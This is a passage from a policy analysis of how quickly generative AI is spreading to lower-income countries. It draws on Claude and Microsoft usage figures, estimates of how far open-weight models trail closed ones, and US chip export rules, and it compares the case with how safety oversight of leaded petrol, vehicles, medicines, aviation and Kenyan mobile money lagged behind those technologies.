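| Singapore | about $84,700 | 58.6% | 4.6 |
| Canada | $53,431 | 33.5% | 2.9 |
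| Indonesia | $4,876 | 11.7% | 0.36 |
| India | $2,481 | 14.2% | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | $1,597 | 8.7% | 0.20 |

Singapore has about four times India's share of AI users but seventeen times its Claude use per person. The index probably exaggerates the gap in overall AI use, because Claude is only one product and is especially popular with programmers, while Indians and Nigerians may do much of their work with free rivals. If Claude were typical of all AI tools, the average user in India would be using AI far less than the average user in Singapore, which would fit the long record of technologies that arrive early but are not used much. Because the index measures use per person, it also doesn't show that India ranks second in the world for total Claude use, behind the United States.

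The index has changed little since. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away. Because the index is relative to the world, a stable value means that a country's use is growing at the same rate as the world's. The ratio in Microsoft's series is also steady, though it is based on different data and a different measure of use. By March 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported slightly more concentration, as the top 20 countries accounted for 48 percent of per-capita use, up from 45 percent.

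Within the United States, the gaps between states were closing quickly. The Gini coefficient for Claude use across states, which would be zero if every state used Claude equally per person, fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025. Anthropic estimated that use could even out in two to five years, while earlier technologies took about half a century to spread fully across the country, but it acknowledges that three months is a short period for such an estimate. A shared currency, a shared main language and good internet access may explain why use is evening out across American states but not across countries.

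### Income is a weaker guide in the middle

Anthropic says the uneven use of Claude around the world is "well-explained by GDP per capita". Microsoft's data also show a close relationship. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and the share of people using AI, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

A correlation this strong across the whole world can come largely from the contrast between rich and poor countries. Microsoft's own country estimates suggest that income predicts AI use much less well among the countries in between. Jordan and Iran had nearly the same GDP per person, about $4,460, but 25 percent of working-age people used AI in Jordan and less than 10 percent in Iran. Some of that difference may be due to poor data, since Microsoft has limited information about Iran. Poor data is a less obvious explanation for India, where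 a higher share of people used AI than in Kazakhstan, even though GDP per person was a fifth as high. Cambodia's GDP per person was almost the same as India's, but its share of AI users was a third as large.

An estimate of a middle-income country's AI use based on its income could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three. This matters for oversight because a government may assume its country is too poor to have many AI users when it already has them. It may also overestimate use and spend scarce money supervising products that few people use yet.

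### What people in lower-income countries use Claude for

Software development was the most common use of Claude in every country that Anthropic tracked in September 2025. It made up a smaller share of use in richer countries, where people used Claude more for education, office work, design and science. The later report found that coursework was most common in the countries with the lowest GDP per person, and personal use in the richest.

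Anthropic explains this as an adoption curve. The first users in a poorer country are often technical people with a specific valuable task, or students, and casual users arrive later. If so, much of the use in lower-income countries comes from a fairly narrow group. A country could have many students and programmers using Claude while its hospitals and ministries barely depend on AI. The need for oversight would then grow more slowly than the number of users, at least for the uses that can do the most harm.

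Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into *automation*, where the user hands over a task and Claude does it with little further input, and *augmentation*, where the two work on it together. Anthropic found that people in lower-use countries were more likely to automate, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. Someone who hands over a whole task has fewer chances to notice a mistake, and in a country with little oversight there may be nobody else to catch it.

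Anthropic states that a 1 percent increase in use per person goes with a roughly 3 percent reduction in automation. Applied over the whole range, this would mean almost no automation in Singapore, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. The categories also shifted quickly, with automation falling from 49 percent of Claude chatbot conversations in August 2025 to 45 percent in November. Anthropic wasn't sure why low-use countries automate more, and suggested that early adopters may be more comfortable with it. The automation label is based on the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the user checked the answer afterwards.

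Countries may also benefit unequally from the same amount of AI use. Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's responses closely follows that of the user's request, and infers that countries with better-educated populations may benefit more. That would give richer countries an advantage even if the gap in access closed.

### Uses that the data miss

A health ministry that runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model on its own server doesn't appear in either series, because its staff don't visit a listed AI site or use Claude. Such copies are probably rare in the poorest countries, where suitable hardware is scarce, but one copy can serve a whole institution.

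AI built into other products is a bigger omission. Companies can add Claude to their own software through an interface called an API, but Anthropic's country figures cover only its chatbot. In the September 2025 report, 77 percent of the API conversations Anthropic sampled were automated, compared with about half on the chatbot. A loan-scoring service in Lagos or a triage tool in a Kenyan clinic could therefore handle thousands of cases a day without changing its country's index. Regulators would most need usage figures for products like these.

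Messaging apps raise a similar problem. Misra and colleagues' published list includes Meta's AI website, but many people use Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp on their phones, where Microsoft can't see their use. The mobile factor makes up for this only if phone users adopt AI at about the same rate as people with Windows computers. That is a strong assumption in a country where most people use the internet mainly for WhatsApp.

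Usage data also miss people who share a device or have someone else use AI for them. Four students who take turns on one library computer may appear as one user, and a community health worker who looks something up for twenty families also counts once. Both situations are more common where devices are expensive, so AI may affect a good deal more people in lower-income countries than are counted as users.

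The AI products available also differ between countries. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so its index can't measure AI use there. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, where American services are restricted or people have limited access to foreign technology. Microsoft's series includes DeepSeek, but its data are thin in Russia and Iran and incomplete in China. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of people in China who use AI rose from 8 percent to 20 percent, or about 195 million people, after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025. An error in that estimate could affect the average for the whole South more than all the change in AI use in low-income countries that year.

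Most of these omissions make AI use in lower-income countries look smaller than it is, while the minimum value for computers raises the estimates for some of the poorest countries. None of them is likely to overturn the broad finding that people in lower-income countries use AI less than people in rich ones. But they make it hard to tell when a particular country's use became substantial, so a ministry that wants to know when its hospitals began to depend on AI would have to ask them.

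## When will frontier AI be widely used in lower-income countries?

If current trends hold, about 29 percent of working-age people in the Global South will use generative AI by late 2029 or 2030, the share that the Global North reached in mid-2026. Some of the poorest countries will probably take until 2033 or later. Firms and governments will need longer to build AI into their daily work, and it is much harder to estimate when they will do so.

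### Which earlier technology is the best guide?

4G took an average of two years to reach a country and electricity took 49, so a forecast for AI depends heavily on which it resembles. Chatbots reach people through phones and connections they already have, so people in Nairobi could open ChatGPT without waiting for a new power station or phone mast. AI's arrival in a country therefore resembles that of 4G or the internet, and may be even faster.

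The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and solar power from a 1954 Bell Labs cell, which gives average lags of 37 and 56 years. Dating AI from the first neural networks in the 1950s would make its spread look just as slow. For oversight, the sensible starting point is the first product that ordinary people could use, which was ChatGPT in November 2022. The lag from that date is close to zero in most countries.

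Deeper use of AI requires organisations to change how they work. One person can ask a chatbot a question without anything else in the office changing, but a bank that wants AI to decide on loans has to digitise its records, change who approves what, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Firms similarly had to reorganise before they got much out of electricity or personal computers, which makes these better comparisons than cars, which needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops.

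On average, countries used personal computers, electricity and the internet at about half the rich-world intensity, so the choice among them as a precedent for AI matters much less for predicting depth of use than for predicting when AI will arrive. The figure for 4G is much higher, but it measures coverage, not use. Intensity of use varied far more between countries than between these three technologies. A tenth of countries used the internet at 13 percent of the rich-world level or less, and another tenth at 109 percent or more. These precedents are therefore a fair guide to how deeply the average country will use AI, but a poor guide for any particular country.

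### When the South might reach the North's 2026 level

Microsoft's figures on AI use, published since 2025, allow a rough projection. InfoQuest reported that 28.8 percent of working-age people in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The South's share was 13.1 percent in the first half of 2025. The midpoints of those two periods, the start of April 2025 and the middle of May 2026, are 1.125 years apart.

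The simplest method assumes that the South keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year:

(16.2 − 13.1) / 1.125 ≈ 2.76 points a year

(28.8 − 16.2) / 2.76 ≈ 4.6 years

On this straight line, the South reaches 28.8 percent in about four and a half years, around the end of 2030.

A logistic curve, the S-shape that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, allows growth to speed up while use is still low. If the curve's ceiling is 100 percent, the logarithm of the odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), rises by the same amount every year. It was −1.892 for the South in early 2025 and −1.643 in mid-2026, and it is −0.905 at the target of 28.8 percent:

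(−1.643 + 1.892) / 1.125 ≈ 0.221 a year

(−0.905 + 1.643) / 0.221 ≈ 3.3 years

This gives a date around September 2029. The table shows how much the answer moves under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the South | Years from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds rise as fast as South Korea's since early 2025 | 1.2 | August 2027 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 100% | 3.3 | September 2029 |
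| Logistic curve, ceiling of 66% (current internet access) | 3.6 | December 2029 |
| Straight line | 4.6 | December 2030 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 35% | 5.2 | July 2031 |
| Straight line at the slower pace of 2025 | 6.3 | September 2032 |

The Korean row is close to a best case because nearly all Koreans were already online. Adoption in the Global South may level off before it reaches 28.8 percent. Four data points can't rule that out, though it would mean that fewer than half of the people now online there ever take up AI.

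Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) defines a user as someone who used a generative AI product "during the reported period", and these periods shortened from half-years to quarters in 2026. Shorter periods should catch fewer occasional users, so growth may have been somewhat faster than the figures suggest.

Extending the North's own trend in the same two ways puts it at 50 to 53 percent by the time the South reaches 28.8 percent. Extending it backwards suggests that the North passed 16.2 percent about 2.5 years before mid-2026. The South's usage lag would therefore grow from about 2.5 years now to between 3.3 and 4.5 years, even though millions more people there would be using AI each year.

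Some southern countries are also far behind the regional average. If its log odds rose at the South's rate, India would go from 14.2 percent in early 2025 to 28.8 percent in 2029. Bangladesh, which started from 6.5 percent, would reach 28.8 percent in early 2033 at the same rate. That date may be optimistic, because sustaining that rate would require many more Bangladeshis to get online.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

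These projections count people who use any generative AI product, including old or weak ones. How soon these people use frontier AI depends on how quickly its abilities reach products they can get and afford. Open-weight models are one way those abilities can reach them.

The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines many tests into one index of capability. It found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual models can be further behind. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. The margins of error on these scores are several points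 wide, so the delays in months are approximate.

The delay is longer for some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and in September open models were about seven months behind on a test of following furniture-assembly instructions. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI safety institute estimated the cyber delay at four to seven months.

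The estimated delay also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag a hospital would notice when using the models with its own patients.

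Most of these estimates measure how long an open model took to match an earlier closed model, which leaves out how far closed models have advanced since. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model at the time scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

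A delay of four to ten months is far shorter than the lags for earlier technologies, and the lagging models are good enough for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open models from mid-2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's business grow quickly.

Downloading such a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). They would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even if compressed to four bits each, more than forty times what a good desktop computer has. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models released a year or less before. A university in Dhaka could therefore run a model about as good as today's best on its own machines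 perhaps a year from now, and could rent a larger open model from a hosting company sooner.

### Cheaper models and cheaper labour

The price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly, even when the newest models stay expensive. In January 2025, Epoch AI described DeepSeek's R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, about four months after o1's first release. These price cuts help a clinic that needs only last year's level of ability more than one that needs the newest model, perhaps because older models handle its patients' language badly.

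A firm deciding whether to use an AI agent compares its cost with the wages of the people who do the work now. Wages vary far more between countries than the cost of computing does. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank paper that models trade in computing across 85 countries, finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices. An agent should therefore cost a firm in Dhaka about as much to run as one in Toronto.

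That gives a rough way to estimate how much longer poor countries will wait before agents become cheaper than people. If the price of a given agent falls by the same factor each year, then

extra delay = ln(wage ratio) / ln(yearly fall in price)

GDP per person is about 21.5 times as high in Canada as in India. If wages differed by the same factor and the price of an AI agent halved every year, the agent would undercut Indian workers about 4.4 years after it undercut Canadian ones. If the price fell to a third each year, the delay would be 2.8 years, and if it fell to a tenth, 1.3 years. The delay for office work is probably shorter, since an Indian programmer or accountant earns well above the national average.

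Low wages delay the use of AI to replace workers much more than they delay other uses. In a district hospital without a radiologist, for example, the alternative to an AI reading of a scan is no reading. Uses like this could come early in lower-income countries because skilled staff are scarce, but the same shortage means there may be nobody on site qualified to notice when the system is wrong.

### The location of computing power

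Most of the world's AI chips are in two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) gives the panel's figures as roughly three-quarters and 15 percent, but those cover only the leading AI supercomputers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024.

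*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries had data centres suitable for advanced AI development, while more than 150 had none. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 0.6 percent of its total data-centre capacity, and the World Bank considers only 5 percent of the region's data centres ready for AI.

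*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because many are open to customers through the cloud. A Kenyan company can send its requests to Virginia or Frankfurt. It has to pay in foreign currency and depend on an international connection, but for most office tasks this is only a nuisance. Location matters more to a ministry that is not allowed to send patient records or tax files abroad. It has to wait for a local data centre or make do with a small model on its own machines.

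Cheap electricity probably won't bring many data centres to poor countries soon. Lokshin finds that several developing economies could produce computing power cheaply, but that small extra costs from regulation, finance and lack of trust cancel the advantage. Buyers want stable rules and enforceable protection for their data. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* emphasises speed more. In its model, a one-year delay costs a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, so investors favour places with fast permits and grid connections over places with cheap power. Governments could subsidise data centres, but Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves many little room to do so, and that helping businesses adopt existing AI is more realistic.

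Lower-income countries will therefore mostly use AI that runs in data centres abroad. This speeds up access, because nobody has to wait for a local one to be built, but it leaves control of the hardware with a few foreign companies and the governments that regulate them.

### American chip rules

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. Its rules for other countries were unsettled in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In May 2026 guidance, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) still required a licence for chips going to companies based in China, wherever the chips were, but was not enforcing other licence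 requirements based on destination.

An interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes three changes relevant to lower-income countries.

The first concerns remote access. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

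The second change restores licence requirements for exports to several groups of countries, including Egypt and Pakistan, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS said it added these five because chips sent there could be diverted. Epoch AI has found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. American companies can still build their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments, so the rule favours American cloud providers over local ones.

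Third, the rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its planned controls on the weights of some models. Most lower-income countries, including Kenya and Bangladesh, are outside the restricted groups, so they face no licence requirement based on destination alone.

The rule covers chips and the data centres that use them, so it does not stop a person in Karachi from opening an American chatbot. It is more likely to affect access through Chinese developers. The leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If these companies can no longer rent American chips in Malaysia or Brazil, they may release new models more slowly, and the open-weight delay of four to ten months could grow. It is too early to tell, since the rule is weeks old and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

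### Dates for access, common use and deep use

Access will come before widespread use. By the end of 2027, most people online in lower-income countries should have access to a model about as capable as the best public models of late 2026. This estimate allows up to ten months for open-weight models to catch up and a few more for companies to offer them cheaply. It assumes that developers keep releasing strong models to the public. If American companies reserve their best models for selected organisations, or Chinese companies stop publishing weights, access could be delayed by years. The estimate excludes people who are offline, including about 900 million in Sub-Saharan Africa.

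Common use, meaning that at least 28.8 percent of working-age people use AI, would come between 2029 and 2033, with India early in that range and countries such as Bangladesh late in it. In much of East Africa it could come later. This forecast assumes that people who come online in the next few years will take up AI about as readily as those already online. If these newcomers are poorer or older, or speak languages that models handle badly, growth could level off well before then. An assistant built into a widely used messaging app could bring the date forward, though Microsoft's data might not include this use.

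Deep use means that firms and public bodies in several sectors depend on AI for routine decisions and would struggle without it. Lower-income countries might reach this point between 2035 and 2045, but that range is largely a guess. Even in the United States, only 13 percent of workers used AI daily at the end of 2025. Vietnam was 14 years behind the United States in personal computers in 1994, and in 2002 about two-fifths of countries were at least nine years behind in internet use. If rich countries reach deep use around 2030, lags of nine to 14 years would put lower-income countries there between 2039 and 2044. Half the nine-year lag would bring the date forward to about 2035.

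If that range is wrong, the most likely reason is its assumption that organisations must reorganise before they can depend on AI. Agents that could digitise a ministry's paper files, set up its software and train its staff would remove much of the delay. The World Bank reports that about 23 percent of formal firms in India already use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, though the gap is wider for advanced uses. The US figure is far above the Census Bureau's 17 percent, and the Indian figure excludes informal businesses, which are the majority.

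National adoption averages are also the wrong signal for a regulator to wait for. One social-security agency can buy a system that decides a million claims and have it running within a year or two, long before most firms in the country use AI for anything important. The oversight lag for that system starts when the agency begins using it, which could be in 2027.

### Is AI progress too fast for historical lags to apply?

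One objection to these dates is that they are all based on technologies that improved far more slowly than AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) called AI the fastest-spreading technology in history, with more than 1.2 billion users in under three years. Researchers cited by the UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. Unlike tractors and telephones, AI can also help people adopt it, by explaining how to use it in their own language and writing the software that connects it to a firm's accounts.

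The usual reply is that obstacles other than the technology now hold countries back. The World Bank argues that firms and governments lack reliable power, organised data, skills, good management and capable institutions, and that without these "access will spread faster than meaningful adoption". Microsoft's 2025 report said that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI. Fink and colleagues add that even clearly superior technologies can spread slowly when infrastructure is missing, habits are hard to change, or people have little reason to adopt them.

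So far the usage data fit the reply better. The best closed models improved greatly between early 2025 and mid-2026. The South's growth sped up, from about 2 percentage points a year in 2025 to a little over 3 in 2026, but the North's did too, and the ratio between them hardly changed. If better models alone could overcome weak infrastructure and missing skills, the South should have started to catch up. A year is a short test, though, and a count of users doesn't measure whether people are giving AI more important work.

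The two sides are partly talking about different obstacles, only some of which better models can remove. Microsoft found that countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access, and a model fluent in Chichewa or Lao would directly help. Agents may also make up for a shortage of programmers. But they can't keep the electricity on in a rural clinic or give an official the legal authority to act on their recommendations. Rapid progress is therefore more likely to speed up common use in already well-connected places than deep use in the poorest countries.

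Slow adoption also does little to protect a country from AI used elsewhere. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with such a tool can target a bank in a country where hardly anyone uses AI.

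## Did safety practices for earlier technologies arrive with them or later?

Safety practices usually arrived later. Rules on leaded petrol, vehicle design, medicines and aircraft reached lower-income countries years or decades after the products did, and the staff to enforce them often arrived even later. In Kenya, however, the central bank supervised mobile money from its launch in 2007, seven years before the country had regulations for it.

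| Technology | Wide use in lower-income countries | Early rules elsewhere | Rules or oversight in lower-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | By the 1970s | Full phase-out in Japan 1983, United States 1996, EU 2000 | Sub-Saharan Africa 2006, Algeria 2021 |
| Road vehicles | After 1970 in many countries | US vehicle-safety law, 1966 | Only 35 countries worldwide had the full set of rules by 2023 |
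| Medicines | By about 1969 | US safety review before sale, 1938 | Nine African countries had well-functioning regulators by 2025 |
| Civil aviation | 1960s | International convention, 1944 | Audits of each state since 1999, with large gaps remaining |
| Mobile money (Kenya) | 2008 | EU rules on electronic money, 2000 | Supervision 2007, regulations 2014 |

These dates mark different kinds of event. A ban on leaded petrol ends the harm once refiners obey it, but a medicines law does little until a country has inspectors and a laboratory. The dates when wide use began are also approximate for every technology except mobile money. The cases are therefore more useful for showing what sped up oversight than for calculating an average lag to apply to AI.

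### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1922 to make engines run better. Two years later, five workers at an American refinery died and dozens went to hospital with convulsions, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*. Sales kept growing anyway. By the 1970s, almost all the world's petrol contained lead, according to the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

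UNEP says that most high-income countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* gives later dates for the end of the phase-out, 1983 for Japan, 1996 for the United States and 2000 for the European Union. UNEP may be counting the first restrictions. Sub-Saharan Africa went unleaded in 2006, 23 years after Japan but only ten after the United States. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, 38 years after Japan. Japan finished 61 years after lead was first added to petrol, so in most places most of the delay came before any country had completed a phase-out that others could copy.

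UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, and it cites studies suggesting that lead reduced children's IQ by 5 to 10 points. The death estimate appears to come from a 2011 study that UNEP commissioned and describes in *The Fuels Campaign*. The estimate is global, so it doesn't show how many people died because poorer countries switched later than rich ones.

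In 2002, when 117 countries still used leaded petrol, UNEP began hosting the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, a group of governments, companies and charities. The partnership helped 86 countries with technical advice and refinery upgrades, and worked to overcome resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. Ghana's environment minister also credited blood tests that showed people's lead levels. Sub-Saharan Africa finished its phase-out within four years.

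The partnership wasn't solely responsible for the decline of leaded petrol. It had more than half of the world market in 1996, but by 2003 most of the Middle East and the former Soviet countries had already given leaded petrol up, according to Fuels & Lubes. The partnership probably mattered most where nobody else would have paid for the tests and refinery work. Unleaded petrol was proven and already on sale in rich countries, but Smithsonian Magazine notes that the campaign had to try to persuade drivers to pay more for it.

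### Road vehicles

The United States passed its first national vehicle-safety law in 1966, 58 years after Ford sold the first Model T. Such rules have spread slowly since then. Only 35 countries, fewer than a fifth of UN members, have laws on all the key safety features, such as advanced braking and protection in front and side collisions, according to World Health Organization figures in the Pan American Health Organization's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue*. This count somewhat overstates the delay because some of the features are recent, so a country that has required seat belts for decades can still miss the full list.

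About 1.19 million people die on the roads each year. Low- and middle-income countries have 92 percent of the deaths but only about 60 percent of the vehicles, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). Those shares imply nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as in high-income countries. DevelopmentAid's *Road safety and traffic accidents*, which draws on WHO's 2023 report, puts the high-income share of vehicles at 28 percent instead of the 40 percent implied by WHO's newer figure. That lowers the ratio to about four and a half.

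The poorest countries have an even higher death rate per vehicle. Low-income countries have 13 percent of road deaths, 9 percent of the world's people and under 1 percent of its vehicles. They have at least 45 times as many deaths per vehicle as high-income countries, but only about three times as many per person. Deaths per person are the better measure of the danger people face, because a minibus in Malawi may carry far more passengers in a day than a family car in Belgium, and more than half of the people killed on the world's roads are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

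Missing vehicle rules explain only part of this gap. Worse roads, higher speeds, slower ambulances and weak policing also cause deaths, and nobody can separate their effects using these totals. Some basic equipment does make a large difference. WHO says wearing a seat belt cuts a vehicle occupant's risk of death by up to half. It also warns that traffic laws have very little influence on drivers who think the police don't enforce them.

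Trade in used cars brings some safety features to poorer countries even where the law doesn't require them. Europe, Japan and the United States send millions of poor-quality used vehicles to low- and middle-income countries, according to UNEP. A fifteen-year-old car from Japan comes with the safety equipment Japan required when the car was new, though that equipment may no longer work. The importing country has no say in what Japan required.

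### Medicines and regulatory reliance

In 1937 a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. By 1969, enough medicines were crossing borders that WHO set up a scheme to certify their quality. Many importing countries still lack a regulator that can check medicines properly.

WHO grades national regulators on a four-level scale, using a tool it launched in 2016. It defines level 3 as a "stable, well-functioning and integrated" regulatory system, as quoted by Devex. By December 2025, 62 countries, about a third of WHO's members, had reached level 3 or an equivalent status, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Nine of those at level 3 were in Africa, including Ethiopia, which had just reached it. WHO has helped countries strengthen their regulators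 since 1996, so even with outside support the work has taken decades. But some regulators were probably competent before anyone graded them, so these dates may exaggerate the lag.

Poor-quality medicines cause harm in the meantime. WHO estimates that one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries may be substandard or falsified. It says sellers often use informal markets and websites, which even a good regulator finds hard to inspect.

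Regulators can shorten part of the delay through *regulatory reliance*, in which a regulator uses another authority's review of a product when making its own decision, instead of repeating all the work. WHO has organised this since 2013 through its Collaborative Registration Procedure. WHO or a trusted national regulator first assesses the product and shares the results with participating regulators, and each then decides whether to approve it for its own country. Regulators made 198 registrations this way in 2025, bringing the total to 1,712, with a product counted once for each country that registered it.

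By relying on another regulator's review, a small agency can approve a drug faster than it could test the drug from scratch. Zambia's regulator approved lenacapavir for preventing HIV infection on November 4, 2025, after 12 working days of review. The American regulator had approved it for the same purpose less than five months earlier. Zimbabwe's review took 18 working days.

A regulator that relies on another country's review is still responsible for its own decision. WHO's list of trusted regulators for medical devices leaves the "ultimate responsibility" with whoever relies on the list (WHO, 2026). A foreign review also can't show whether a Zambian warehouse keeps a drug at the right temperature, or how the drug affects patients there. A country has to monitor the drug after approval to learn that, and monitoring has spread much less evenly. WHO's drug-monitoring programme has 182 member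 countries, which sent 3.2 million reports of possible side effects in 2025. WHO's Africa region sent 82,059 of these, or 2.6 percent, although about one in seven of the world's people live there. Only 20 countries have reached level 3 or 4 for drug monitoring in WHO's assessments.

Reliance may soon matter for AI in hospitals, because many regulators treat diagnostic software as a medical device. But reliance on device reviews is much newer. WHO published its first list of trusted device regulators, with 12 names, in July 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). A ministry that wanted to rely on another regulator's review of an AI X-ray assistant would be among the first to use the list.

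### Civil aviation

Countries agreed in 1944 to follow common safety standards for international flights, and many African states had a national airline by the early 1960s. For decades, nobody systematically checked whether each government could enforce the standards. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, began systematic checks in 1999, after fatal accidents rose in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

ICAO audits how well each country's government oversees airlines and airports. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, auditors in the latest round used a list of 790 questions about the country's laws, staff, inspections and ability to get problems fixed. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. Anyone can compare countries' scores online in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, which makes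 weak oversight hard to conceal.

By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 countries. The average score across 159 of them rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024. At that pace, the average would reach 90 percent in the late 2050s.

The scores for individual tasks are more revealing than the average. These are ICAO's figures for two of its regions, in percent:

| Task | West and Central Africa, 2014 | West and Central Africa, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2014 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 |
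|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic aviation law | 67.9 | 82.6 | 78.9 | 84.5 |
| Qualified technical staff | 34.5 | 61.0 | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| Continuing inspections | 34.5 | 48.5 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Resolving safety problems | 28.5 | 35.7 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

West and Central Africa has nearly caught up with Europe on aviation law, where the gap shrank from 11 points to two. The gap in resolving safety problems shrank only from 41 points to 35. Passing a law doesn't give an agency the political support it needs to ground an airline's unsafe planes. The technologies themselves have followed a similar pattern. They now reach poorer countries quickly but are still used much less there.

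Individual countries can improve much faster than the average. Nigeria's score rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 91 percent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 had improved by an average of 21 points and 39 had fallen by an average of 15. Changes to the questions may explain some of these differences, but countries can evidently lose oversight capacity they have built.

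Auditors also find problems faster than governments fix them. They recorded 2,862 new problems in 2025 and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). Small countries can hand some oversight work to a shared regional agency, such as the East African Community's, but they remain legally responsible. ICAO warns that they still need enough of their own staff to deal with that agency.

Deaths from weak oversight are hard to count. ICAO shows that there have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years would have produced with today's traffic. It credits its audits, along with better technology and other measures, but the comparison can't separate these causes. ICAO also has an interest in its own programme looking effective.

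### Mobile money in Kenya

M-Pesa lets people send and store money with a basic mobile phone. When the phone company Safaricom asked Kenya's central bank for permission to launch it, fewer than one in five Kenyans had a bank account. Kenya had few laws on payment services run by companies that weren't banks. The central bank could have refused on those grounds, but it examined the design and issued a "letter of no objection" in February 2007.

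*Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Muthiora, 2015) describes the conditions that came with the letter. Safaricom had to cap the size of payments and customers' balances, which limited how much anyone could lose. It had to keep customers' money in a trust account that neither Safaricom nor its creditors could touch. It also had to send the central bank monthly reports, so officials could see how people were using the service.

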